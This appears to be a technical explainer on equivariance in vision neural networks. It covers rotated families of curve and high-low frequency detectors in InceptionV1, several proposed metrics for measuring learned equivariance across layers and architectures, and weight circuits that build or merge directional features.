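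Another series of drawings turned the angle into a curve by rounding its corner in stages. The strongest response rose at each stage, and the space between the streaks filled in until it formed the triangle. Rounding the corner should have made little difference if the neuron needed only an edge at the right orientation, so the result is strong evidence against that explanation. However, the neuron might respond just as strongly to a very different shape that the drawings did not include.

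Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, treat classic tuning curves as slices through a landscape with many more dimensions. Orientation and radius make a two-dimensional slice. The neuron may have other peaks outside it, which sampling the slice more finely would not reveal.

### Ordinary photographs again

To find out what 3b:379 responds to in practice, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, and opposing curve, which meant a curve more than 45 degrees from the neuron's angle. The sample contained equal numbers of images from each activation band, so strong responses, which are rare, were well represented.

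The labels separated clearly by activation, with curves at the highest activations and opposing curves at the lowest. The labeller didn't know the responses, so he could not have adjusted his judgements to fit them. However, he was the only labeller, was an author of the study, and labelled images for only one of the ten neurons. The results support the claim that 3b:379 detects curves, but they don't directly test whether the other nine neurons are copies of it.

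Cammarata had placed many of the images that excited the neuron outside the two curve categories. When the researchers traced the responses back through the weights to see which parts of these images had caused them, they often found faint curves that he had missed. After labelling hundreds of images, he had begun to see afterimages of curves and could no longer trust his eyes on subtle ones. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the network's own computations to correct the human labels. A second person labelling the same images would have provided an independent check.

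The neuron 3b:379 fires in only about 11% of cases, which is weak evidence about what it detects, because a detector of any uncommon thing, such as bottle caps, would also fire rarely. Clear curves are a small minority of the cases where 3b:379 fires, so a critic could say that it usually fires for something else.

Cammarata and colleagues answer by weighting each case by the strength of the response. If p(a) is the probability of activation a, and c(a) is the fraction of images at that level with either curve label, the share of the neuron's average activation that comes from curves is

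Σ a p(a) c(a) / Σ a p(a).

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 in ninety cases and 10 in another ten. The ten strong cases are a tenth of the total but supply 100 of the 190 units of activation, or 53%. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together contribute 55% of the activation.

The weighting makes sense because a later layer receives the response multiplied by a weight, so a strong response has more influence than a faint one. The measure may even understate the importance of strong responses, since pooling keeps only the largest value in each block. But only 55% of the total comes from images with a curve label. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. The figure is good evidence that the neuron responds mainly to curves, but rather weak evidence that it responds only to them. Olah and colleagues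 likewise accept that the tests don't rule out a rare second kind of stimulus.

### Gaps, echoes and fragile responses

A heatmap for every neuron takes up a lot of space, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew *radial tuning curves*. In these plots, the direction from the centre gives the orientation of the curve in the image, and the distance gives the strength of the neuron's response. Each detector appears as a petal pointing towards the orientation it responds to most strongly, and gaps between petals show orientations that no detector covers.

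The two large gaps in mixed3b are at the top of the plot, with smaller ones at the bottom. Double curve detectors fill some of this space. Gorton repeated the synthetic tests in 2024 and also found gaps between the neurons. Some of those gaps contained curve features spread over several neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) also described the neurons' coverage of orientation as coarse and gappy.

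A gap in the family breaks the equation at the start of this section, because reordering a list of numbers can't change its largest value. If a curve at one angle produces a top response of 0.9, and the same curve turned by 36 degrees falls in a gap where no detector exceeds 0.3, the second list of responses can't be a reordering of the first. An analyst can easily check for gaps by plotting the largest of the ten responses against the angle of the stimulus. In a complete and evenly spaced family, the plot repeats every 36 degrees with shallow dips between detectors, while a gap produces one deep dip.

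Curve detectors in the earlier layers, conv2d2 and mixed3a, have a different irregularity. They respond to one range of orientations and, more weakly, to the opposite range. These weaker responses, which Cammarata and colleagues call *echoes*, are gone by mixed3b.

A family with echoes can still be equivariant. If every member has an echo of the same strength, the tuning curves all have the same shape, with a large bump and a small one 180 degrees away. Echoes do make a single neuron's response harder to interpret, because a moderate response could mean either a faint curve at its preferred angle or a strong one facing the other way. If the echo were as strong as the main response, the family would repeat after 180 degrees, as line detectors do.

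Extra peaks are common, so a test should always cover all 360 degrees of rotation. In *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016), units in convolutional networks typically had several peaks as an object turned about a vertical axis, unlike the cells in monkeys' visual cortex they were compared with.

The third irregularity is the most serious problem for the idea that the neurons are exact copies. The heatmaps for drawn curves contain thin wisps, where a barely visible change in orientation or radius moves the response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that the detectors are fragile, and they saw the same behaviour in other families, as early as the Gabor filters in conv2d1. Two neurons with matching broad bumps may have quite different wisps, in which case the family would look equivariant in a smoothed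 plot but fail on individual images.

Even so, the basic pattern has reappeared elsewhere. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve neurons by setting the weights by hand, and these responded to the drawn curves much as the natural ones do. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) plotted radial tuning curves for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and passes information between them. Each curve feature in the network's second layer responded to a specific angle, and together the features covered the full circle.

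### Controls for a single family

The advice that follows is a set of recommendations, and only the points with a named study behind them come from published work.

Rotating an image by 36 degrees requires interpolation, which blurs fine detail, and a neuron may respond less for that reason alone. In a family of ten, only the half turn, which is five steps of 36 degrees, avoids this. An analyst can compare each detector with its opposite under an exact half turn, and then see how much worse the match is at 36 degrees. The analyst can also rotate an image by 36 degrees and back again. The content ends where it began, so any change in the response comes from the blurring.

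Rotating a square photograph also leaves empty corners. If the program fills them with black, it adds straight edges that rotate with the picture, and these neurons are sensitive to edges. The analyst can avoid this by rotating a larger piece of the photograph and then cropping it. A source patch √2 (about 1.41) times as wide as the final one is large enough for any angle. The centre of rotation should be the position where the analyst reads the response, or the curve will move away from that position as it turns.

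Drawn stimuli can have a hidden orientation of their own. One test in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used textures built from waves at right angles to each other, which, according to the article, do not look exactly the same after every rotation. Drawn curves have a milder version of this problem because the pixel grid renders some angles more smoothly than others. It is sensible to draw each curve many times with tiny shifts in position and angle, and to report the spread of the responses as well as the average.

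Rotating only the photographs that activate the family most strongly tests it where it is most likely to look equivariant. Gorton's practice of drawing examples from ten equal intervals of activation would work here too. The values before ReLU are also worth recording, since ReLU can hide real differences between members.

Steps of 36 degrees are too coarse because they could land on every detector's preferred angle and miss everything in between, including any gap. Steps of about five degrees would show the shape of each peak in the responses and how far the responses drop between peaks.

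The copy of the network is also worth checking against the original. Gorton found small errors in one layer of a widely used copy of InceptionV1. Converting the model from one software library to another had introduced the errors, which significantly changed its behaviour. A tester using that copy might have wrongly attributed the effects of these errors to the neurons.

Finally, the test needs a baseline to show what a poor result looks like. Fel and colleagues described the network's response to curve orientation as a sum of regular waves. Because enough waves can reproduce any pattern, they also reported a baseline. For a neuron family, a suitable baseline is ten neurons picked at random from the same layer and put through the same procedure.

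### When to call a family approximately equivariant

Olah and colleagues set no threshold for calling the curve detectors approximately equivariant. The criterion recommended here separates two questions that the word "approximately" tends to merge: whether the members are copies of one another, and whether any are missing.

For the first question, let a_k(θ) be detector k's average response to stimuli at angle θ, and let φ_k be its preferred angle. Fit a single tuning curve T to all ten detectors, using half the images. On the other half, compute

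E = Σ (a_k(θ) − T(θ − φ_k))² / Σ (a_k(θ) − m)²,

where both sums run over all detectors and angles, and m is the average of all the responses. E is 0 if the detectors are exact shifted copies, and 1 if the shared curve predicts no better than a constant. The members count as copies if E is far below its value for random neurons and not much above the error that blurring alone produces. Because every detector has its own φ_k, uneven spacing does not raise E. Some analysts may want to give each detector its own scale factor as well. That will lower E, but they should say that they have done it, since strict equivariance requires the copies to respond equally strongly.

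The answer to the second question depends on how the spacing of the preferred angles compares with the width of T. If T falls to half its height 25 degrees from its peak, two neighbouring detectors 36 degrees apart cover every angle between them at half strength or more. If they are 70 degrees apart, neither reaches half strength in the middle 20 degrees. The analyst should report such gaps by angle, because an average over the whole circle would hide them.

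By this standard, the published plots for mixed3b suggest that the family's members are good copies of one another but that their coverage is incomplete. An analyst could reasonably use one member to predict another's broad tuning, but not its response to a particular image, and should not assume that every curve has a neuron that responds well to it.

Even that verdict took a long time to reach. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months on it, although they say they had grasped the basics at first glance.

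## Measuring equivariance across a whole network

Testing one family at a time is too slow for a network with thousands of neurons. To measure how much equivariance a whole layer contains, or to compare networks, an analyst needs a number that a program can compute for every neuron. Several groups have proposed such measures, which differ mainly in how they treat the rule ρ(g), the change in the responses that should accompany a transformation g of the image. Some researchers estimate the rule from data, some look for it among pairs of neurons, and others fix it in advance or avoid specifying it. That choice largely determines what kind of equivariance a measure can detect.

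### Fitting the rule

In 2014, Lenc and Vedaldi estimated the rule from photographs. For each transformation g, they fitted a matrix A and a vector b so that

f(g·x) ≈ A f(x) + b

held as closely as possible over many images. The difficulty is the size of A, which has an entry for every pair of activations. For a small patch of a hand-designed edge representation, A already had about a million entries, and an unrestricted fit did badly on new images. The best fit allowed only five non-zero entries per row, so each new response was a mixture of at most five old ones. A pure swap of neurons needs only one. AlexNet needed about 25, which is further from a swap.

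They then tested whether the maps were good enough for the rest of the network to use. AlexNet's first guess was wrong for 43% of ordinary photographs and 75% of photographs turned by 90 degrees. With a map inserted after the first convolutional layer to compensate for the turn, the error fell to 44%. With the map after the fifth layer, it fell only to 53%. This is good evidence that the outputs of AlexNet's early layers change in a simple way when the picture turns, even though nobody designed the network to handle rotation. Early layers also keep most of the picture's detail, which makes it easier to compensate for the turn there.

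Lenc and Vedaldi also counted invariant channels, defined as those the map could leave unchanged without making classification more than 5% worse. By this measure, 255 of the 256 channels in the fifth layer were invariant to horizontal flips, but only 56 were invariant to quarter turns. The count for flips may include channels that actually swap with a mirrored partner. For example, detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs both support the label "dog", so a map that failed to swap them might do little harm to classification.

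Equivariant sparse autoencoders have since put learned matrices of this kind to use in interpretability.

### Matching channels

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, looked only for the narrow form of equivariance. They wanted an automatic replacement for the manual inspection that Olah and colleagues had done. For a channel c and a transformation g, their score is

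E(c, g) = max over c′ of S( f(g·x)_c , g·f(x)_c′ ),

where f(x)_c is the channel's feature map and S measures the similarity of two maps. The program runs the network on the turned picture and takes channel c's map. It also runs the network on the original picture, turns every channel's map, and looks for the one that best matches. If c has a rotated copy in the layer, the copy's map should match. The layer's score is the average over its channels.

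A companion score for invariance compares c only with itself. The printed formula does not rotate the map, but when Bruintjes and colleagues checked their method on filters with full rotational symmetry, the filters scored as perfectly invariant. That is possible only if the map rotates with the picture.

A layer with three channels shows how the two scores differ. Suppose that one channel detects horizontal lines, one detects vertical lines and one detects round spots, and that each has a map of two by two positions. List the four values clockwise from the top left, so that a clockwise quarter turn moves each value one place along and the last to the front. The picture has a long horizontal line at the top, a short vertical line at the bottom right and a spot at the bottom left:

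- horizontal: (8, 8, 0, 0)
- vertical: (0, 0, 4, 0)
- spot: (0, 0, 0, 6)

Turning these maps gives (0, 8, 8, 0), (0, 0, 0, 4) and (6, 0, 0, 0). We then turn the picture itself and run the network again. The long line is now vertical and on the right, the short line is horizontal and at the bottom left, and the spot is at the top left. The table shows the correlation between each new response and each turned map.

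| Response to the turned picture | Turned horizontal map | Turned vertical map | Turned spot map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (0, 0, 0, 4) | −0.58 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Vertical (0, 8, 8, 0) | 1 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Spot (6, 0, 0, 0) | −0.58 | −0.33 | 1 |

The best value in every row is 1, so the layer's equivariance score is 1. The invariance scores are on the diagonal, and only the spot detector's is high. If the layer had no vertical detector, the best match for the horizontal detector would be the spot detector, at −0.33, and the layer's equivariance score would fall to 0.33.

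The correlations in the table are Pearson correlations, which subtract each map's average before comparing the maps. Earlier researchers had mostly used cosine similarity, which skips that step. The maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 5 to every value gives (6, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 5, 6) and raises the cosine similarity to 0.99, although the peaks are still in different places. The Pearson correlation is −0.33 in both cases.

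This matters when comparing layers, because average activation varies with depth. Bruintjes and colleagues measured equivariance both ways after each block of ResNet-44, a convolutional network trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10. The cosine scores correlated with activation size at 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the Pearson scores. A layer could therefore look equivariant under cosine similarity just because its activations were large.

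Taking the best match can inflate the score, because with enough candidates one will match by chance. Suppose a late layer has 800 unrelated channels, each with a map of 49 independent values. The correlation between two such maps typically has a magnitude of about 0.14, but the highest of 800 will be around 0.46. If the program picks the best match separately for each image, as the formula suggests, a layer without any copies would still score well above zero. Averaging each pair's correlation over many images before picking the best would remove most of this effect.

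### Six ImageNet models

Bruintjes and colleagues applied the score to six image classifiers that other groups had trained on ImageNet. Four were convolutional networks: two EfficientNets, a ResNeXt and Inception-V3. The other two, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, both divide the image into patches, but MLP-Mixer combines the patches with simpler layers. Using 2,000 validation images, they measured equivariance to diagonal shifts of 1 to 32 pixels and to rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

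Models with more translation equivariance in their early and middle layers tended to be more accurate. Rotation equivariance measured before the pooling step near the end of the network had little correlation with accuracy. Both results are tentative because there were only six models, and they differ in many ways besides equivariance. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

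The more useful result for interpretability is that, in the early parts of all six networks, the equivariance score for rotation was higher than the invariance score. These layers therefore relied more on rotated versions of a feature in different channels than on single features that look the same when rotated. Olah and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by inspecting neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, and the score extends it to networks that nobody had examined this way. Chance matches could account for part of the gap, since only the equivariance score takes a maximum over channels. For translation the two scores were the same, so the networks did not use separate channels for different positions.

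### Infinitesimal transformations

Quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts only rearrange pixels, which keeps the comparison clean but leaves out everything in between. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured the effect of a vanishingly small transformation instead. For rotation, let R_t be a turn by a small angle t. Their measure starts from

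L f(x) = limit, as t → 0, of ( R_t⁻¹ f(R_t x) − f(x) ) / t.

To estimate the derivative, one turns the image slightly, runs the network, turns the output back, and divides its difference from the original output by the angle. If the function is exactly equivariant, the derivative is zero. When the output is a list of class scores, there is nothing to turn back, so the derivative is the rate at which the scores change with the angle. For example, if the score for "dog" rises from 5.00 to 5.02 over a tenth of a degree, the rate is about 0.2 per degree. The *local equivariance error* is the squared length of the derivative, averaged over images and divided by the number of outputs.

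The chain rule for derivatives lets us split this error among the layers. Each layer's contribution is its own error multiplied by the amount that later layers amplify or shrink it. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from the steps that shrink the feature maps and from non-linear steps such as ReLU. In vision transformers and Mixers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches.

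Gruver and colleagues attribute most of this to *aliasing*, in which a pattern too fine for the grid shows up as a coarser one. For example, a wave with seven cycles across a row of eight pixels, sampled once per pixel, gives the same values as a wave with one cycle. If the fine wave moves a seventh of a pixel to the right, the coarse wave in the samples moves a whole pixel to the left. A layer that receives these samples therefore responds as if the pattern had moved in the wrong direction. ReLU can cause aliasing even when its input is smooth, because cutting off negative values creates sharp corners, which contain fine detail.

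In ResNet-50, each layer contributed almost the same share of the equivariance error for rotation and scaling as for translation, which supports the view that aliasing is a shared cause. Tests with whole-pixel shifts don't detect aliasing, because a convolutional layer can pass them by construction and still respond irregularly when an object moves by half a pixel.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

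Gruver and colleagues also compared 410 trained classifiers and found that more accurate models had lower equivariance error. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks, transformers and Mixers did not differ significantly in this error. But Bruintjes and colleagues, who measured something different, found less equivariance in the vision transformer and Mixer than in convolutional networks.

| | Gruver and colleagues | Bruintjes and colleagues |
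|---|---|---|
| Part of the network compared | Class scores at the output | Feature maps at several depths |
| Transformations | Infinitesimal shifts, rotations and shears | Shifts of 1 to 32 pixels, turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees |
| A perfect result means | The class scores do not change | Some channel's transformed map matches |
| Trained models | 410 | 6 |
| Result for transformers | Level with convolutional networks of equal accuracy | Lower in early and middle layers |

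Class scores have no position or angle, so the comparison of 410 models measures invariance at the output, which a network can reach without orderly families inside. The results of Bruintjes and colleagues show the same pattern. After pooling, their vision transformer had the highest rotation score of all six models, although its score had been low in the earlier layers. The convolutional networks with the most rotation equivariance in the earlier layers, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-V3, had the least at the end.

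More recent measurements also suggest that the answer depends on depth. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) records how each channel's activity is spread over the positions in the image. It then uses canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted combinations of positions that agree best before and after a transformation. The equivariance score is the average agreement. The invariance score is high only if the same combinations work both before and after the transformation.

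They applied this to networks trained on ImageNet, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and small changes of position and size. The convolutional network ResNet-101 was much more equivariant than the vision transformer ViT-B/16 in the early layers, but only slightly more by the last layer. Equivariance in ResNet-101 fell from 0.94 to 0.51, while in ViT-B/16 it started at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 in the middle and ended at 0.47.

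Part of the transformer's equivariance comes from its position encodings, the signals that mark each patch's location in the image. Removing them from the trained network lowered its average score from 0.56 to 0.47.

An analyst looking for feature families should give more weight to measurements at intermediate layers than to those at the output. Judging by the intermediate measurements, convolutional networks are a better place to look than vision transformers, although Bruintjes and colleagues tested only one standard vision transformer.

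### Width and training

Bruintjes and colleagues expected small networks to learn more equivariant features because they need efficient representations more. They trained versions of one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with one, two, four and eight times the basic number of channels. The wider versions had less translation equivariance in their intermediate layers, though all versions were about equally invariant at the end of the network. Chance matches can't explain this, because a wider layer has more candidates to match and should score higher by luck.

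The result is relevant to whether families will remain useful in larger models, but the experiment covered only translation. Rotated copies in separate channels might respond differently to width. Gruver and colleagues found that larger models were more equivariant, but they measured equivariance at the output and compared models within architecture series such as EfficientNet.

*Data augmentation*, which alters training images at random, affects equivariance differently depending on the alteration. Bruintjes and colleagues found that random crops, which shift the picture, and RandAugment, which applies a random mixture of changes, both increased translation equivariance from the middle layers onwards. Horizontal flips had no significant effect on it. Lin and colleagues trained a small ResNet with random rotations, shifts and changes of size. Equivariance in its deeper layers was about 0.62,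 compared with 0.45 without augmentation, and invariance also rose.

Large rotations gave a different result. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on handwritten digits at random angles. The networks classified over 98% of test digits correctly. Their outputs became more invariant during training, but the equivariance of their layers did not increase, apart from a small jump at the start. Kvinge and colleagues concluded that the invariance arose mainly in the final layers.

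Their main measure rotates each channel's activation map and compares it with the same channel's response to the rotated image. Even a perfect family of curve detectors would score poorly, because rotating the image moves the activity to a different channel. The result therefore doesn't rule out rotated copies of a feature in different channels.

An experiment by Bruintjes and colleagues fills part of this gap, because their score allows matches between channels. They trained a seven-layer network on three versions of a digit dataset: upright digits, digits rotated by random multiples of 90 degrees, and rotated digits whose labels included the angle. Rotation equivariance was similar in all three until the late layers. The early layers learned rotated copies even from upright digits, and rotating the digits did not noticeably add more.

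This is a small version of the test that could explain why rotated families fade in the middle layers of InceptionV1. Turned digits did not produce more rotated copies in the middle layers, although one might expect them to if upright training photographs were the only reason for the fading. This evidence is weak because a network with 20 channels per layer has little room for rotated copies of complex shapes, and digits are much simpler than dogs.

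Training can also improve equivariance. Gruver and colleagues found that more training data and better training recipes reduced the equivariance error at the output at least as much as an anti-aliasing filter did. One of the recipes relied heavily on blending pairs of training images, which has no clear connection with equivariance. They also fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer on the rotated digits that Cohen and Welling had used. It misclassified 1.14% of the digits, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's network with built-in rotsation equivariance, though the best specialised network in the comparison misclassified only 0.68%.

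Learned equivariance was less reliable on unfamiliar images. In both convolutional networks and transformers, the equivariance error was larger on test photographs than on training photographs, and larger still on medical images.

### Measuring without a known rule

All these measures restrict the form of the rule. Schlesinger and colleagues try to avoid this by comparing relationships between images. They run a set of images through a layer and record how similar each pair of responses is. They then do the same with every image rotated, and compare the two tables of similarities using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which is 1 when the tables match up to a scale factor.

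CKA works because many equivariant rules leave these similarities unchanged. In a family of curve detectors, for example, rotating the images reorders each list of responses in the same way. The dot product of two lists is a sum over detectors, so reordering the terms does not change it. Any *orthogonal* rule, meaning one that preserves lengths and angles, also leaves dot products unchanged. If the rule is known to be orthogonal, a CKA below 1 rules out exact equivariance.

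Schlesinger and colleagues showed that a measure can be badly misleading if it assumes the wrong rule. They compared a network that was equivariant by construction with three ordinary ones, using sets of points in space instead of images. The local equivariance error ranked the equivariant network last, at 1.00, and an untrained network first, at 0.25. The untrained network's error was low because its output barely changed with its input, which made its derivative tiny. CKA ranked the networks correctly, with the equivariant network first, the one trained on rotated data next, and the untrained one last.

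Kvinge and colleagues had encountered the same problem in 2022, when networks with random weights gave more rotation-invariant predictions than trained ones, probably because the untrained networks were insensitive to the input in general.

The score of Lin and colleagues has a different weakness. It doesn't require a known rule for positions, but it compares each channel only with itself. When Schlesinger and colleagues tested it on a network whose channels mix in a known way as the image rotates, it gave the same result as it would for lost information. A rotated feature family would also lower this score, at least for rotations large enough to move activity from one member to another.

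CKA largely misses aliasing, which the Lie derivative detects well. In one test, carelessly shrinking a feature map raised a direct measure of equivariance error by 62%, but CKA did not reflect the increase. CKA can also fall when a layer keeps all its information but changes by a rule that isn't orthogonal.

Schlesinger and colleagues trained ordinary networks on six kinds of task, from image recognition to predicting fluid flow. Training on rotated data raised the last layer's score for most tasks, but not for colouring greyscale photographs, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position. The networks and datasets were small, so the study is more useful for understanding the measure than for understanding current vision models.

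### Newer vision models

Most of the models in the 2022 and 2023 comparisons were ImageNet classifiers. Several measurements from 2026 cover general-purpose *encoders*, which turn images into features that other programs use. One of these encoders is DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels.

*What DINO saw* (2026) tests DINOv2 by transforming photographs, computing features for each patch, and moving the features back to their original places. A simple classifier then uses the features to outline objects. It scored 0.762 on untouched photographs, 0.760 on photographs shifted with wrap-around at the edges, and 0.456 on photographs rotated by a quarter turn. Because moving the features back corrects only their positions, the drop after rotation shows that their contents changed, though possibly by a regular rule.

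*On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) looked for such a rule by fitting linear maps to DINOv2's features, much as Lenc and Vedaldi had done for AlexNet. The maps accounted for 71% to 80% of the variation in the features after a shift, 43% to 45% after a rotation in the image plane, and 27% to 36% after a rotation that turns an object to show a different side. Orthogonal maps did worse in every case. Rotation therefore changes DINOv2's features in a partly regular way, but much less so than a shift does.

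Whole-image features are not rotation-invariant in other encoders either. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the features of original and rotated images in several models, including CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL. Similarity fell as the angle increased in all of them, most steeply in DINOv2. Equivariant features would also change with the angle, so this result doesn't show whether the encoders are equivariant. None of these figures comes from matching individual channels, so the encoders could still contain families of rotated features like those in InceptionV1.

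The result is clearer for hue. Sun changed the hue of rendered objects in small steps around the colour wheel and measured how the features of trained vision networks changed. Between 84% and 88% of the variation in the features consisted of waves that complete one or two cycles per turn of the wheel. For these waves, changing the hue by an angle Δ rotates one pair of feature combinations by Δ and another pair by 2Δ. The same pairs worked for objects of different shapes.

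However, in a like-for-like comparison, these simple waves accounted for 98% of the variation in an untrained network and 87% after training. Much of the regularity therefore came from the images and the architecture, so a high score on a trained network is not by itself evidence that training produced the regularity. Sun's preprint also describes a random rotation of the features that scored better than a correctly fitted rule on a geometric measure but ruined the network's later computations. Testing whether the rest of the network can use the transformed features, as Lenc and Vedaldi did, guards against this kind of error.

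### From a score to a family

A layer's average score doesn't show how equivariance is distributed across its channels. A layer of 100 channels that each score 0.6 has the same average as a layer with 60 perfect copies and 40 channels with no partner, but only the second layer would save an analyst much work. CKA gives a single number for the whole layer and does not identify partners.

The channel-matching score comes closest to identifying families, because the program has to find a partner for each channel. An analyst could record these partners and check that they stay the same from image to image. For a family of four detectors a quarter turn apart, following the partners through four turns should lead back to the first detector. The analyst could use this check to find candidates for closer study, but it would miss or distort some real families. With ten curve detectors, as in InceptionV1,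 a quarter turn rotates a curve to an orientation roughly midway between those of two detectors, so even ten perfect copies would not get a perfect score.

A match also doesn't show that people can understand the channels. If one polysemantic neuron responds to certain cat heads and cars, and another responds to their mirror images, the two match perfectly under a flip, but an analyst still has to work out why cats and cars activate the same neuron.

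## Using symmetry to read circuits

When two neurons respond to rotated versions of the same feature, an analyst can expect their input weights to be rotated copies of each other too. Much of the practical value of equivariance comes from this, because a network has far more connections than neurons.

Olah and colleagues attribute the matching behaviour of features in a family to a symmetry in the weights. They describe three types of circuit in InceptionV1. An invariant-to-equivariant circuit combines features that have no direction into a family of directional ones. An equivariant-to-invariant circuit merges a family into a feature that has no direction. An equivariant-to-equivariant circuit connects families in two layers, with weights that depend on the angle between the earlier feature and the later one.

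### Invariant to equivariant

The high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other. They could get their direction from the layer below, if conv2d2 already had neurons for texture boundaries at each angle. Or the direction could first appear in mixed3a, from the arrangement of inputs that have no direction themselves. The detectors would respond to images the same way in both cases, so an analyst has to look at the weights to tell which is true.

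*High-Low Frequency Detectors* starts with a single neuron, 3a:110. Most of its strong inputs from conv2d2 fall into two groups, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse textures. One of these groups excites the neuron from the left of its patch and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. The researchers found the same two groups behind the other detectors in the family, with the weights arranged at different angles.

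They checked this grouping with *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few shared patterns. Write W_(i→k)(u) for the weight from input neuron i to detector k at position u in the patch. The approximation is

W_(i→k)(u) ≈ h_i H_k(u) + l_i L_k(u).

The nonnegative numbers h_i and l_i give neuron i's share in the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. H_k and L_k are small maps of positive and negative weights for detector k. This method returns two groups whenever an analyst asks for two, so the researchers also tested the groups on synthetic textures. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and the texture's orientation had little effect on either.

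In the maps, the low-frequency group inhibits a detector wherever the high-frequency group excites it, with nearly equal strength. The maps have the same shape from one detector to the next, but are rotated. An analyst can therefore summarise the main weights into all fifteen detectors with two lists of input neurons, one map and fifteen angles.

InceptionV1's architecture may have made this result unusually clean. The connections from conv2d2 to mixed3a pass through a step with only a few channels, which pushes the weights towards a few shared patterns. But the researchers found similar groups in other networks, including some without such a step.

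In InceptionV1, the same kind of circuit produces a mirrored pair of neurons. One detects a human to the left of an animal, and the other detects a human to the right of an animal. Human detectors excite each neuron from the side where the human should be and inhibit it from the other side. Other inputs, mainly dog detectors, inhibit it from the human's side. The two neurons' weights are left-right mirror images of each other.

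### Equivariant to invariant

Colour centre-surround neurons show the reverse process. For example, a neuron may respond to green surrounded by purple. At the left edge of the green area, purple is on the left and green is on the right, so a contrast detector with green on its right should excite the neuron there. At the right edge, the detector with green on its left should excite it. Each contrast detector has its positive weights at a different place around the centre, and the weight pattern rotates with the detector.

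Olah and colleagues describe the centre-surround circuit as the high-low pattern transposed, meaning that the rows (inputs) and columns (outputs) of the weight table are exchanged. In the high-low circuit, one group of inputs feeds many outputs, and the weights rotate from output to output. The centre-surround circuit instead has many inputs feeding one output, with the weights rotating from input to input.

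Sometimes one kind of circuit directly follows the other. InceptionV1 combines a general colour signal with a black-and-white signal to make detectors for colour on one side and black and white on the other. It then combines these directional detectors into neurons that detect a colourless centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse.

Circle detectors also combine directional parts. An early circle detector receives input from complex Gabor detectors, which respond to lines and edges. It has positive weights for lines tangent to the circle. A neighbouring neuron uses the same kind of input but has positive weights for lines along the radius, so it responds to lines that spread out from a centre.

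Curve detectors feed circle detectors and *evolute* detectors in a similar way. Judging by the name, evolute detectors respond to shapes whose sides bend inwards. This circuit recurs at several sizes. Curves in conv2d2 feed a small circle detector in mixed3a, curves in mixed3a feed a medium evolute detector in mixed3b, and curves in mixed3b feed large detectors of both kinds in mixed4a. An analyst who understands one of these circuits can use it as a first guess for the others.

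A circuit can also discard only part of the direction. In mixed3b, neuron 345 detects vertical boundaries between objects. High-low frequency detectors for vertical boundaries strongly excite it, whichever side has the fine texture. The boundary detector therefore repeats after a rotation of 180 degrees, while its inputs repeat only after 360. Boundary detection is a common use of the high-low family. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranked the neurons in mixed3b by the strength of their connections to this family, and eight of the top twenty helped detect boundaries.

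In later layers, detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feed a neuron that responds to a dog's head facing either way. The symmetry group here contains only the horizontal flip and the identity, and the weights from one detector are the mirror image of the weights from the other.

### Mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning

Neuroscientists have found a related effect in one face-selective area of the macaque brain, where neurons respond similarly to the left and right profiles of a face but differently to a frontal view. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, looked for the same tuning in artificial networks. They studied activity rather than weights, and used different networks, so their results are a useful independent check on what Olah and colleagues reported about flips.

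They showed AlexNet three-dimensional objects from nine angles, from one profile to the other, and recorded how much each layer's responses differed between every pair of views. They then measured whether these differences stayed the same when one view in each pair was replaced by its mirror image. The resulting index is high when a layer distinguishes between viewing angles but not between left and right. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer onward, where each neuron receives input from every position. An untrained AlexNet showed no such jump.

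The explanation has two steps. During training, the convolutional layers become more equivariant to horizontal flips, so mirroring the picture approximately mirrors each feature map. The next layer then pools over positions. If g is the flip, f the convolutional layers and h a pooling step such as taking the average, then

h(f(g·x)) = h(g·f(x)) = h(f(x)).

The first equality holds because f is equivariant, and the second because an average does not depend on the order of the values. For example, a row of responses 0, 3, 1 becomes 1, 3, 0 after the flip, with the same average. When Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the first fully connected layer with plain averaging, they found very similar tuning, which supports this account.

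This mechanism requires each channel to respond to a mirrored picture with a mirrored version of its own map. In the dog-head circuit, mirroring the picture instead moves the activity from the channel for left-facing heads to the channel for right-facing heads. Averaging over positions would not merge those two channels, so the network needs suitable weights from both.

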